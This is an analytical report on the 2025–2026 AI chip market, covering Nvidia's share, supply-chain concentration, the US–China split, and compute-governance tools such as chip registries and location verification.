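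There is less evidence about Chinese chips and Trainium. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* gives a lower figure than the 77% implied by the chips' peak speeds. At $20,000 per 910C, matching one H100 would cost about $33,000 using the 60% figure, compared with $26,000 using peak speed. Better software could narrow this gap. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in 26 days for one new model. SemiAnalysis planned to add Trainium3 to its tests in 2026, but the case for Trainium2 as a low-cost chip still rests mainly on its unit cost and peak speed.

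Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, may also remove much of the TPU v7's advantage. Using early results from the cloud company CoreWeave, Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, nearly twice as much as a B200 in a rack. But they find that its cost per token is about two-thirds of the B200's at moderate speeds and a third at high speeds. That would be a larger saving than the TPU's 19%, although the tests used different models. CoreWeave ran its test on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results.

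## Testing whether supply has diversified or split in two

Google's and Amazon's cheaper chips have not yet clearly reduced Nvidia's lead. Nvidia supplied more than 60% of the computing power sold in every quarter of 2024 and 2025, although Google's TPUs may have gained ground in 2026. Nvidia's American rivals depend on the same factory in Taiwan and the same few memory makers as Nvidia does.

More evidence suggests that supply is splitting into an American and a Chinese chain than that it is diversifying, but the split is incomplete. Nvidia no longer expects to sell data-centre chips in China, yet Chinese companies still got about two-thirds of their computing power from foreign-designed chips in early 2026. Huawei's business abroad is mostly bids and plans.

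### World totals and growth

The major designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier, lower total of more than 15 million, largely because its Nvidia and Google data stopped around the end of October. The chips in that total would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Total sales had probably passed 30 million H100e by late 2026, since Nvidia's estimated output for the year would add about 13.6 million on its own.

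Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Recent growth has been slower, at about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. Sales rose from about 0.9 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025.

Part of the faster long-run growth comes from adding vendors to the count, because Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Epoch AI expected this to matter little because it estimated that the three accounted for less than 10% of production at that point. But its table shows them with a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024.

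### Why Nvidia's share can be 42%, 64% or 86%

The table shows vendor shares for the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter in Epoch AI's January table. The shares are based on 325,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips instead of 575,000, in line with Epoch AI's later correction.

| Vendor | Share of chips | Share of computing power | Share of spending on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 42% | 64% | 79% |
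| Google | 32% | 21% | 7% |
| Amazon | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| AMD | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Huawei | 8% | 4% | 7% |

Nvidia's share of computing power is higher than its share of chips because its chips are faster than most. Its share of spending is higher still because Epoch AI's dollar totals include Nvidia's profit margin but count TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers.

Akimitsu (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain published in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives one firm an even higher share, about 86% of AI chips. In a table, Akimitsu attributes the figure to unnamed analyst estimates without specifying whether it is a share of revenue or of the number of chips. It most likely measures revenue and leaves out custom chips, which their owners mostly keep. Removing Google and Amazon from the spending column raises Nvidia's share to 87%.

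Revenue better measures Nvidia's commercial position, while computing power better shows whose chips run the world's AI. Neither shows the options of a typical buyer in 2025, who could rent a TPU or a Trainium but not buy one.

### Whether Nvidia's share is falling

In Epoch AI's January table, Nvidia's share of computing power stays between 61% and 65% from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The true share was probably a few points higher, because the table counts too many Trainium2 chips.

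Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia a 65.5% share for the last quarter of 2025. Its figures seem to come from a later version of Epoch AI's data, since Huawei's total is the same and Amazon's is consistent with the correction. Most of the apparent rise from 61% in the previous quarter is therefore due to the correction. With Amazon corrected in both quarters, Nvidia's share rises only from 64% to 65.5%.

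Google's share rose from 13% to 22% over those two years, but it took that share from smaller vendors. Amazon, AMD and Huawei together fell from 25% to 13%, though some of that fall is also due to the Amazon correction. These shares are uncertain by several percentage points. If Google had shipped a quarter more computing power than estimated, which is within Epoch AI's usual range, Nvidia's share at the end of 2025 would have been 62%.

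The 2026 figures may show the first real sign of diversification. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling about 2 million H100e in the third quarter. Nvidia's revenue for the same months, divided by the B300's estimated price, suggests it sold 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, or 3.9 to 5.3 million H100e. TPUs would then have had 38% to 51% as much computing power as Nvidia's chips, up from 34% a year before. The low end is barely an increase, and Nvidia's total could be higher or lower depending on how many new Rubin systems it shipped.

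### Concentration among designers and among factories

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones. For the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, the calculation is:

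65.6² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² = about 4,800

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about two here. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index also depends on the measure used. For the third quarter of 2025, the shares in the table above give about 3,000 for chips, 4,600 for computing power and 6,300 for spending.

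The next table places chip designers among the other layers of the supply chain, using Akimitsu's figures for the rest.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chip designers, by computing power | 66% (Nvidia) | about 4,800 | 2.1 |
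| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The packaging score is 90², or 8,100, because Akimitsu leaves out small companies whose individual shares are unknown. This is a minimum, but including those companies would raise the score to at most 8,200, even if one company held all of the other 10%.

Suppose Nvidia's share fell to 40% and three American rivals each rose to 20%. The index for designers would drop to 2,800, a large improvement. But if all four still sent their chips to TSMC, the index for packaging would not change. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon supplied 97% of the computing power at the end of 2025, and TSMC made nearly all of it, so grouping the chips by manufacturer gives an index of about 9,400.

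More designers could still give buyers room to bargain over price, and a fault in one company's design would affect fewer of them. But an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would stop all four suppliers at once. A new designer also doesn't necessarily increase the world's supply of chips. When packaging or memory is scarce, a TPU can take capacity that would otherwise go to an Nvidia chip. Nvidia is also well placed to reserve capacity first, since its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

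Akimitsu argues that the main danger from a concentrated input is losing it altogether, because a higher price usually has little effect on the final product. The effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of the cost:

percentage rise in product cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

This describes gallium well, a metal used in power electronics and optical links, because it makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost. HBM, by contrast, accounts for about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips, so a 30% rise in its price would add about 20% to that cost. A shortage of HBM can therefore hurt buyers through both price and supply.

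### Where the market's boundaries lie

A single worldwide index treats every chip as an option for every buyer. Two narrower indices give very different pictures.

A buyer outside China that wanted to own its chips in 2025 could choose mainly between Nvidia and AMD. Counting only those two, Nvidia had 93% of the computing power sold in the last quarter, and the concentration index was about 8,700. Google's decision to sell complete TPU systems therefore matters more to these buyers than the modest change in world shares suggests.

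China's market, by contrast, has become much less concentrated. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that IDC counted about 4 million chips in 2025, including about 2.2 million from Nvidia, 812,000 from Huawei, 265,000 from Alibaba's T-Head, and 116,000 each from Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. The concentration index fell from about 3,500 on these figures to about 2,000 on IDC's market shares for the first half of 2026.

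The improvement is smaller than it looks, because these shares count chips rather than computing power, and Huawei supplies most of the computing power from Chinese designs. Chinese designers also share a few factories, as American designers do. Cambricon and Huawei both need memory from CXMT, for example, so a new Chinese designer may be able to get supplies only if an existing one gets less.

### Four tests for a split

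If the two chains had separated completely, each would make its own parts, serve its own customers and run its own software. The table compares that outcome with the evidence.

| Test | In a complete split | Evidence in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Chinese chips contain no foreign parts | Foreign memory is in about a third of Huawei's estimated output | Continued dependence, but declining |
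| Customers | Chinese companies neither buy nor rent American-designed chips | They still use many, but few new ones arrive legally | Dependence now, with a split developing |
| Sales abroad | Some countries rely on Chinese chips | Bids and plans, with no large delivery reported | No Chinese bloc outside China |
| Software | Programs for one chain do not run on the other | Models move easily, but low-level code does not | Partial split |

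Even a complete split would leave the two supplies very unequal in size. Huawei made 2.9% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025. IDC's count implies that other Chinese vendors shipped about 840,000 chips that year. If each of those chips had been as powerful as Cambricon's Siyuan 590, all the Chinese designers together would have supplied only about 4% of the computing power sold worldwide.

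The result of the parts test depends on stockpiles. In Epoch AI's model for 2026, chips with Korean or smuggled HBM make up 34% of Huawei's output by number and 43% by computing power. That share will fall as the stockpile runs out, but the fall would suggest independence only if Chinese memory makers replaced the lost supply.

The American-designed chain also depends on Chinese materials. Akimitsu puts China's share of primary gallium production at 99% and its share of rare-earth processing at 90%. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. China dominates production mainly because it has the refineries. Gallium occurs in trace amounts in aluminium ore, which many countries have, so others could build their own refineries, but until they do, neither chain will be independent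 of the other.

For customers, it helps to separate the chips Chinese companies already use from the ones they are adding. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that foreign designs provided 1.9 million of the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese companies in early 2026, or 68%. New legal sales of foreign-designed chips have almost stopped. Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, as secwatch.observer notes.

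Those 1.9 million H100e would keep China dependent, but perhaps not for long. If Huawei makes the 880,000 H100e estimated for 2026 and computing power from foreign chips stays the same, Chinese chips will provide about half of the total by the end of the year. If Chinese companies also lost all the chips they rent abroad, which the November 2026 rule makes possible, the foreign share would fall to about a third. Smuggling and new rentals would slow this change. Losing the rentals would also leave Chinese companies with less computing power, so a more complete split could make them worse off.

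### Sales of Chinese chips abroad

Epoch AI assigns every Huawei AI chip to Chinese customers because, as of April 2026, it had found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Several possible deals outside China have appeared since.

| Place | What Huawei is reported to be doing | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America (June 2026) | Considering the use of Ascend chips in the region | Intention |
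| Egypt (August 2026) | Competing to build an AI data centre for the government | Bid |
| Malaysia (September 2026) | Offering the Ascend 910C for a state AI project | Under evaluation |
| Huawei's cloud service (November 2026) | Renting Ascend 950s to customers outside China | Open to customers |

The Malaysian project is the most advanced of the possible chip purchases. The government has budgeted 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) for computing that would keep national data under domestic control. In *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, Wang (2026) reports that the number of chips was unclear and that Malaysia had not announced a supplier. In *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report, Сизов (2026) adds that choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government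 known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. The Trump administration had warned countries the year before not to buy this hardware.

The purchase would be small and would matter mainly as a precedent. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on 910Cs at $20,000 each, it would get about 24,700 chips, or 19,000 H100e. That is about 2% of the computing power in Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The real number would be lower, because the project also has to pay for servers, networks and buildings.

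Malaysia would not necessarily join a Chinese bloc by buying Chinese chips. Its data centres already hold large numbers of Nvidia chips, so the country would be using both supply chains. Sizov quotes one person familiar with the government's discussions as saying that the government sees the decision as purely commercial.

The other cases are further from a sale. In Egypt, US officials are working on a rival offer. In Latin America, the head of Huawei's regional cloud business has said only that the company is considering deploying Ascend chips (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). The cloud service is already operating, but customers can rent a chip without it leaving China. In the Gulf, the large approved purchases by the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain are of Nvidia chips.

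Low exports are weak evidence that foreigners don't want Chinese chips, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home and every chip it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers. Exports would be a better test of foreign demand if Huawei had chips to spare. For now, even a delivery of 20,000 chips would mainly be evidence that Huawei or Beijing thought a foothold abroad was worth having fewer chips at home.

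### Whether software runs on both chains

How easily software moves between American and Chinese chips depends on the kind of software. A trained model is mostly a large set of numbers, its weights, which any chip with enough memory can store. Developers usually write the model's instructions in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to code written for the specific chip. The two supply chains differ in this bottom layer, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. Engineers have to rewrite and retune programs that use CUDA directly to make them run well on Huawei's Ascend chips.

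Trained Chinese models regularly run on American-designed chips. SemiAnalysis has tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu on them. According to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models. Because there are so few Huawei chips outside China, any of these models hosted elsewhere almost certainly run on American-designed hardware. OpenRouter is only one platform, but its figures show that demand for Chinese models does not automatically create demand for Chinese chips.

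Training is harder to move, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends showed. The Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, which should reduce rewriting, but a program compiled for an Nvidia chip still cannot run on it unchanged.

Researchers also favour Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips named in AI papers and projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, of which 44,715, or 91%, are of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's mentions and the total are both growing by about 11% a year, so its share is almost unchanged. Mentions are a weak measure of software dependence, since leading AI companies publish little about their hardware and researchers may name a chip they could easily have replaced. A better test would be to move the same training program from Nvidia chips to Ascends and record the engineering time, failures and final speed.

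## Using sales data to govern AI through its hardware

Compute governance means steering or limiting AI development by monitoring or controlling the chips it needs. Nearly every proposal for it assumes that someone knows how many chips exist, who has them and where they are. Public sales estimates give only a rough picture of this. Those estimates alone could reveal a hidden group of chips only if it totaled at least about a million H100 equivalents (H100e). The companies that design, make and sell the chips have much better records, and most of the proposed tools would give a regulator access to them.

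### Why regulators look at chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the engineering behind 20 proposed mechanisms and lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because a government can stop a sale, and quantifiable because operations can be counted. A trained model has none of these properties once its developer has released it, since anyone can copy the file.

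The number of companies involved also matters. Very few companies supply advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while many more supply models. Akimitsu puts the concentration index for the use of leading models at about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal-sized providers.

The sales record supports these premises unevenly. Smuggling and foreign rentals have shown that exclusion leaks. Counting works well for whoever holds the invoices and badly for everyone else. The basic sum is simple:

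chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared − chips scrapped or still in stock

Any error in the count of chips made causes an equal error in the number unaccounted for. If the count is off by a million, a regulator could overlook a million hidden chips or accuse someone of hiding a million that never existed.

### Five tools and the records they need

The readiness ratings in the table mostly follow Ansari, who based them on published research. "Near-term" means a tool needs engineering work but no basic research.

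| Tool | Records it needs | Who holds them | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Chip types, hours of use, customers' identities | Cloud companies and data-centre owners | Ready for self-reports; identity checks near-term |
| Chip registry | Serial number, owner and site of each chip | Factories, designers, server makers, owners | Near-term |
| Tracing from factory to data centre | Invoices, shipping and customs records | Vendors, distributors, customs agencies | Ready for trade data |
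| Location checks | Approved site of each chip, and a signal from the chip | Designers and owners | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Treaty declarations | All of the above, plus access for inspectors | Governments | Inspections ready; metering inside the chip needs research |

A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large training runs and any cluster with fast enough networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act still places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Both systems relied on companies to report their own figures, and Ansari notes that neither came with an independent technical check. Sales records could provide a partial check.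 For example, a company that bought 100,000 chips but reported a cluster of 40,000 would have to explain where the other 60,000 were.

Nvidia has begun collecting some of this information for itself. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that these smaller cloud companies must name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published the requirement, and nothing suggests that a regulator sees the lists.

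A registry would track each chip by serial number from the factory to the scrapyard. Starting one is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to register, but if the world's stock of computing power keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, they would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. That would still leave about 30 million H100e unregistered, and anyone planning to evade the registry would look for those chips.

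Tracing is the way to bring older chips in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose collecting several years of sales records from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, from start-ups, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Domestic authorities would see everything, while foreign inspectors would check samples. Samples can be surprisingly small. If a fraction f of the chips on a list is missing, the chance that a random check of n chips finds at least one gap is:

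1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the listed chips are missing, checking 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, but if only 0.05% are missing, they need to check about 6,000. This works only if the inspectors choose which chips to check and the owner has no time to bring in substitutes. It also can't detect chips that were never on the list.

Declarations under a treaty are the most demanding use of sales data. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. That threshold is far lower than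 the 758 H100s at which the November 2026 rule on rentals applies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

Inspectors could start such work with basic equipment such as cameras and clipboards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. Meters built into the chips would require fewer visits, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

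### How a chip can prove where it is

The leading way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip replies to a server in Singapore with a round trip of four milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China.

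Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as its key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider protecting the key the main security problem. Someone who extracted it could put an ordinary computer near the server to answer in the chip's place.

The method is cheap but imprecise. Ansari quotes Brass and Aarne's estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as putting the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Johor from Singapore, just across the strait.

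A location check has two larger gaps. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, so the check can't show whether it has been smuggled, is broken or is still in its box. And if a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip still passes, because the check only verifies its location. Identifying the user requires the cloud company's customer records.

### US proposals as of early December 2026

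No US law yet requires AI chips to report their location, but Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The idea dates from May 2025, when Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, told Reuters that much of the technology needed was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

The resulting Chip Security Act is one of three bills that lawmakers want to attach to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected when the plan emerged in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed to add them to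 the package, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Both chambers still have to pass the package.

| Bill | Main provision |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block other licences |
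| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to align their rules |

Only the first would create new records. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, and audits would be of little use unless the department added short-notice visits. The final text may differ from the March version.

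The industry's public and private positions seem to conflict. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Trade groups also want proof that the technology works at global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that only deployment can prove this, and points to working prototypes on H100s.

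Nvidia has since made a test at scale more likely. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States, except the largest, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software combines server data with signal delay and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia had sold roughly 12 to 14 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2026, so current coverage is about 1%. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. A smuggler's front company could also agree to install the software and then not do so, so it is important that someone follows up when chips do not report.

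Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect, so a system for finding missing chips would become one for disabling them.

### Custom chips have few record-keepers

Google and Amazon don't sell most of their custom chips to outside customers, so a regulator has no sale to trace. If the chips go into a data centre in the United States, they aren't exported either, and the Chip Security Act would not apply. Outside estimates of how many of these chips there are can be badly wrong. Epoch AI overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by 1.1 million until Amazon published the figure.

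A reporting duty would easily solve this problem. Every quarter, a regulator could ask TSMC how many AI chips it had packaged for each customer. The answers would cover nearly all American-designed chips, and would have prevented the Trainium2 error. Because TSMC is a Taiwanese company, the United States would need to get Taiwan's cooperation or make reporting a condition of access to American technology.

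Having more chip designers therefore does little harm to a count made at the factory, but it makes a count based on Nvidia's accounts less complete every year. By the end of 2025, TPUs already provided nearly 4 million H100e that Nvidia's records don't include.

Location records for custom chips probably exist too. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its TPUs across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Google designs, owns and operates these chips, so the records are self-reported. Google also has little reason to smuggle its own hardware, so a regulator would worry more about an unreported training run, which a chip count cannot detect.

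When an outside financing company buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, the buyer, the operator and the user can be three different companies. A registry with a single field for "owner" would soon become misleading.

### Chinese chips need Chinese records

Scher and colleagues include Huawei among the companies whose records their agreement would need. American law can stop TSMC from making Huawei's dies, but only Beijing could compel Huawei to report its sales.

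Counting Chinese designs would technically be no harder than counting American ones, because the Chinese supply chain also depends on a few factories. However, a Chinese declaration would have to specify whether it counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations, because the choice changes the total in H100e by a factor of two.

Without cooperation, outsiders must infer Huawei's chip output, and their estimates for 2025 differed by a factor of four. This will get harder as Huawei uses up its foreign HBM and switches to Chinese supply, because much of what analysts know about Huawei's memory comes from the shipments of Samsung and its distributors.

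For now, Huawei's output is small by world standards. That is reassuring for judging who leads in AI, but much less so for enforcing a ceiling, because the 880,000 H100e it is estimated to produce in 2026 would be enough for 88 clusters of 10,000 H100e.

### How large a cluster could stay hidden

Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing power into China by the end of 2025. xAI's two Colossus sites, among the largest AI installations in the world, had about 554,000 H100e between them at the time. The range is 1.3 million H100e wide, which is 2.4 times that total, and the smuggled chips could have provided anywhere from about half the computing power of the two sites to nearly three times as much.

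Other errors in the public data are of similar size. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's computing power was about 7% below Nvidia's own count, and the same percentage error in Nvidia's total sales through the end of 2025 would be about 900,000 H100e. The Trainium2 error was 740,000 H100e. Subtracting known chips from estimated sales could therefore reveal a hidden stock of about a million H100e or more, but not one of 100,000.

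Records for a single buyer can reveal gaps far too small to appear in any world total, such as the gap of about 111,000 H100e that Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed found. If Nvidia is right that it has since located nearly all of those chips, such an audit can also produce a false alarm.

Physical evidence can reveal even smaller clusters. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of training time and useful evidence with a figure of 1,472 watts per H100, derived from CoreWeave's disclosures.

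| Cluster size | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Evidence useful to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 147 MW | Under 3 hours | Satellites, electricity data, sales records |
| 10,000 H100e | 15 MW | 1.2 days | Satellites, electricity data, sales records |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.5 MW | 12 days | Sales records, black-market monitoring; satellites less reliable |
| 100 H100e | 0.15 MW | 4 months | Sales records, black-market monitoring |
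| 16 H100e | 0.02 MW | 2 years | Sales records, black-market monitoring |

Whistleblowers could help at every size. The sales records in the table are complete and name each buyer. Only the companies have such records, and public estimates could not replace them at any of these sizes.

With present public data, the smallest purpose-built site that can practically be detected probably holds around 10,000 H100e, since satellites can spot the building and its electrical equipment. The threshold is considerably higher if the owner puts the chips in an existing data centre, because a satellite can't distinguish smuggled Nvidia chips from Huawei's or from ordinary servers. Someone could also divide 554,000 H100e among 55 sites of about 10,000 each, or 554 sites of 1,000. The smaller sites would each draw about as much power as a large office building, and probably only an informant or sales records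 that name the buyers would expose them.

### Objections and replies

Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on computing power becomes looser over time. Suppose that algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Three years from now, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could do what takes 80,000 today, and inspectors would need to find clusters an eighth of the size. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's output, or adapt a released model with typically less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original. Scher and colleagues respond by proposing limits on research into better algorithms as well as on chips, which would be far more intrusive than any registry. Even without such limits, the number of chips still restricts how many copies of a model someone can run and how many experiments a developer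 can try. Efficiency gains therefore seriously weaken the case for fixed training thresholds, but they do less to weaken the case for counting chips.

Distributed training is a more direct threat to detection. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic for a monitor to notice. A developer can also split the work among cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could be presented as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, since a chip has a manufacturer wherever it ends up. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each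 group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. It is still unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the largest clusters. If it can, the limit of 10,000 H100e for visible sites will matter much less and serial-number records will become much more important.

Companies also have good reasons to keep their sales records private. Customer lists and delivery dates reveal business plans, and a government might use a registry to favour some companies or punish others. Some of these risks are avoidable. TSMC could report quantities without designs, a location check can reveal only a general area, and the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes detailed reports while keeping industrial secrets confidential. But companies would still have to trust the government to keep their data confidential. Brian Mast's release of protected export-licence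 data was very useful to researchers, but it is unlikely to encourage companies to volunteer more.

The last objection is that tracking will drive buyers to untracked chips. A government that dislikes sending location data to an American company, or fears that Washington could switch its chips off, has a reason to consider Huawei. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own development, while very lenient ones let evasion continue. Few buyers could switch to Huawei now, because it cannot meet demand even in China. Nvidia's customers are so short of chips that they reportedly hand over their own customer lists to get them. Tracking is therefore unlikely to cost Nvidia many sales soon, although an off-switch would provoke more resistance than a registry.

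That leverage may not last. Ansari suggests that chipmaking could become dispersed enough to undermine hardware controls by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. If work on meters inside chips began in 2027, the development times above imply that they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and 2035, which could be too late. Factory reports, registries and software location checks could be in place years earlier, and they depend more on governments' willingness to demand the records than on new technology.
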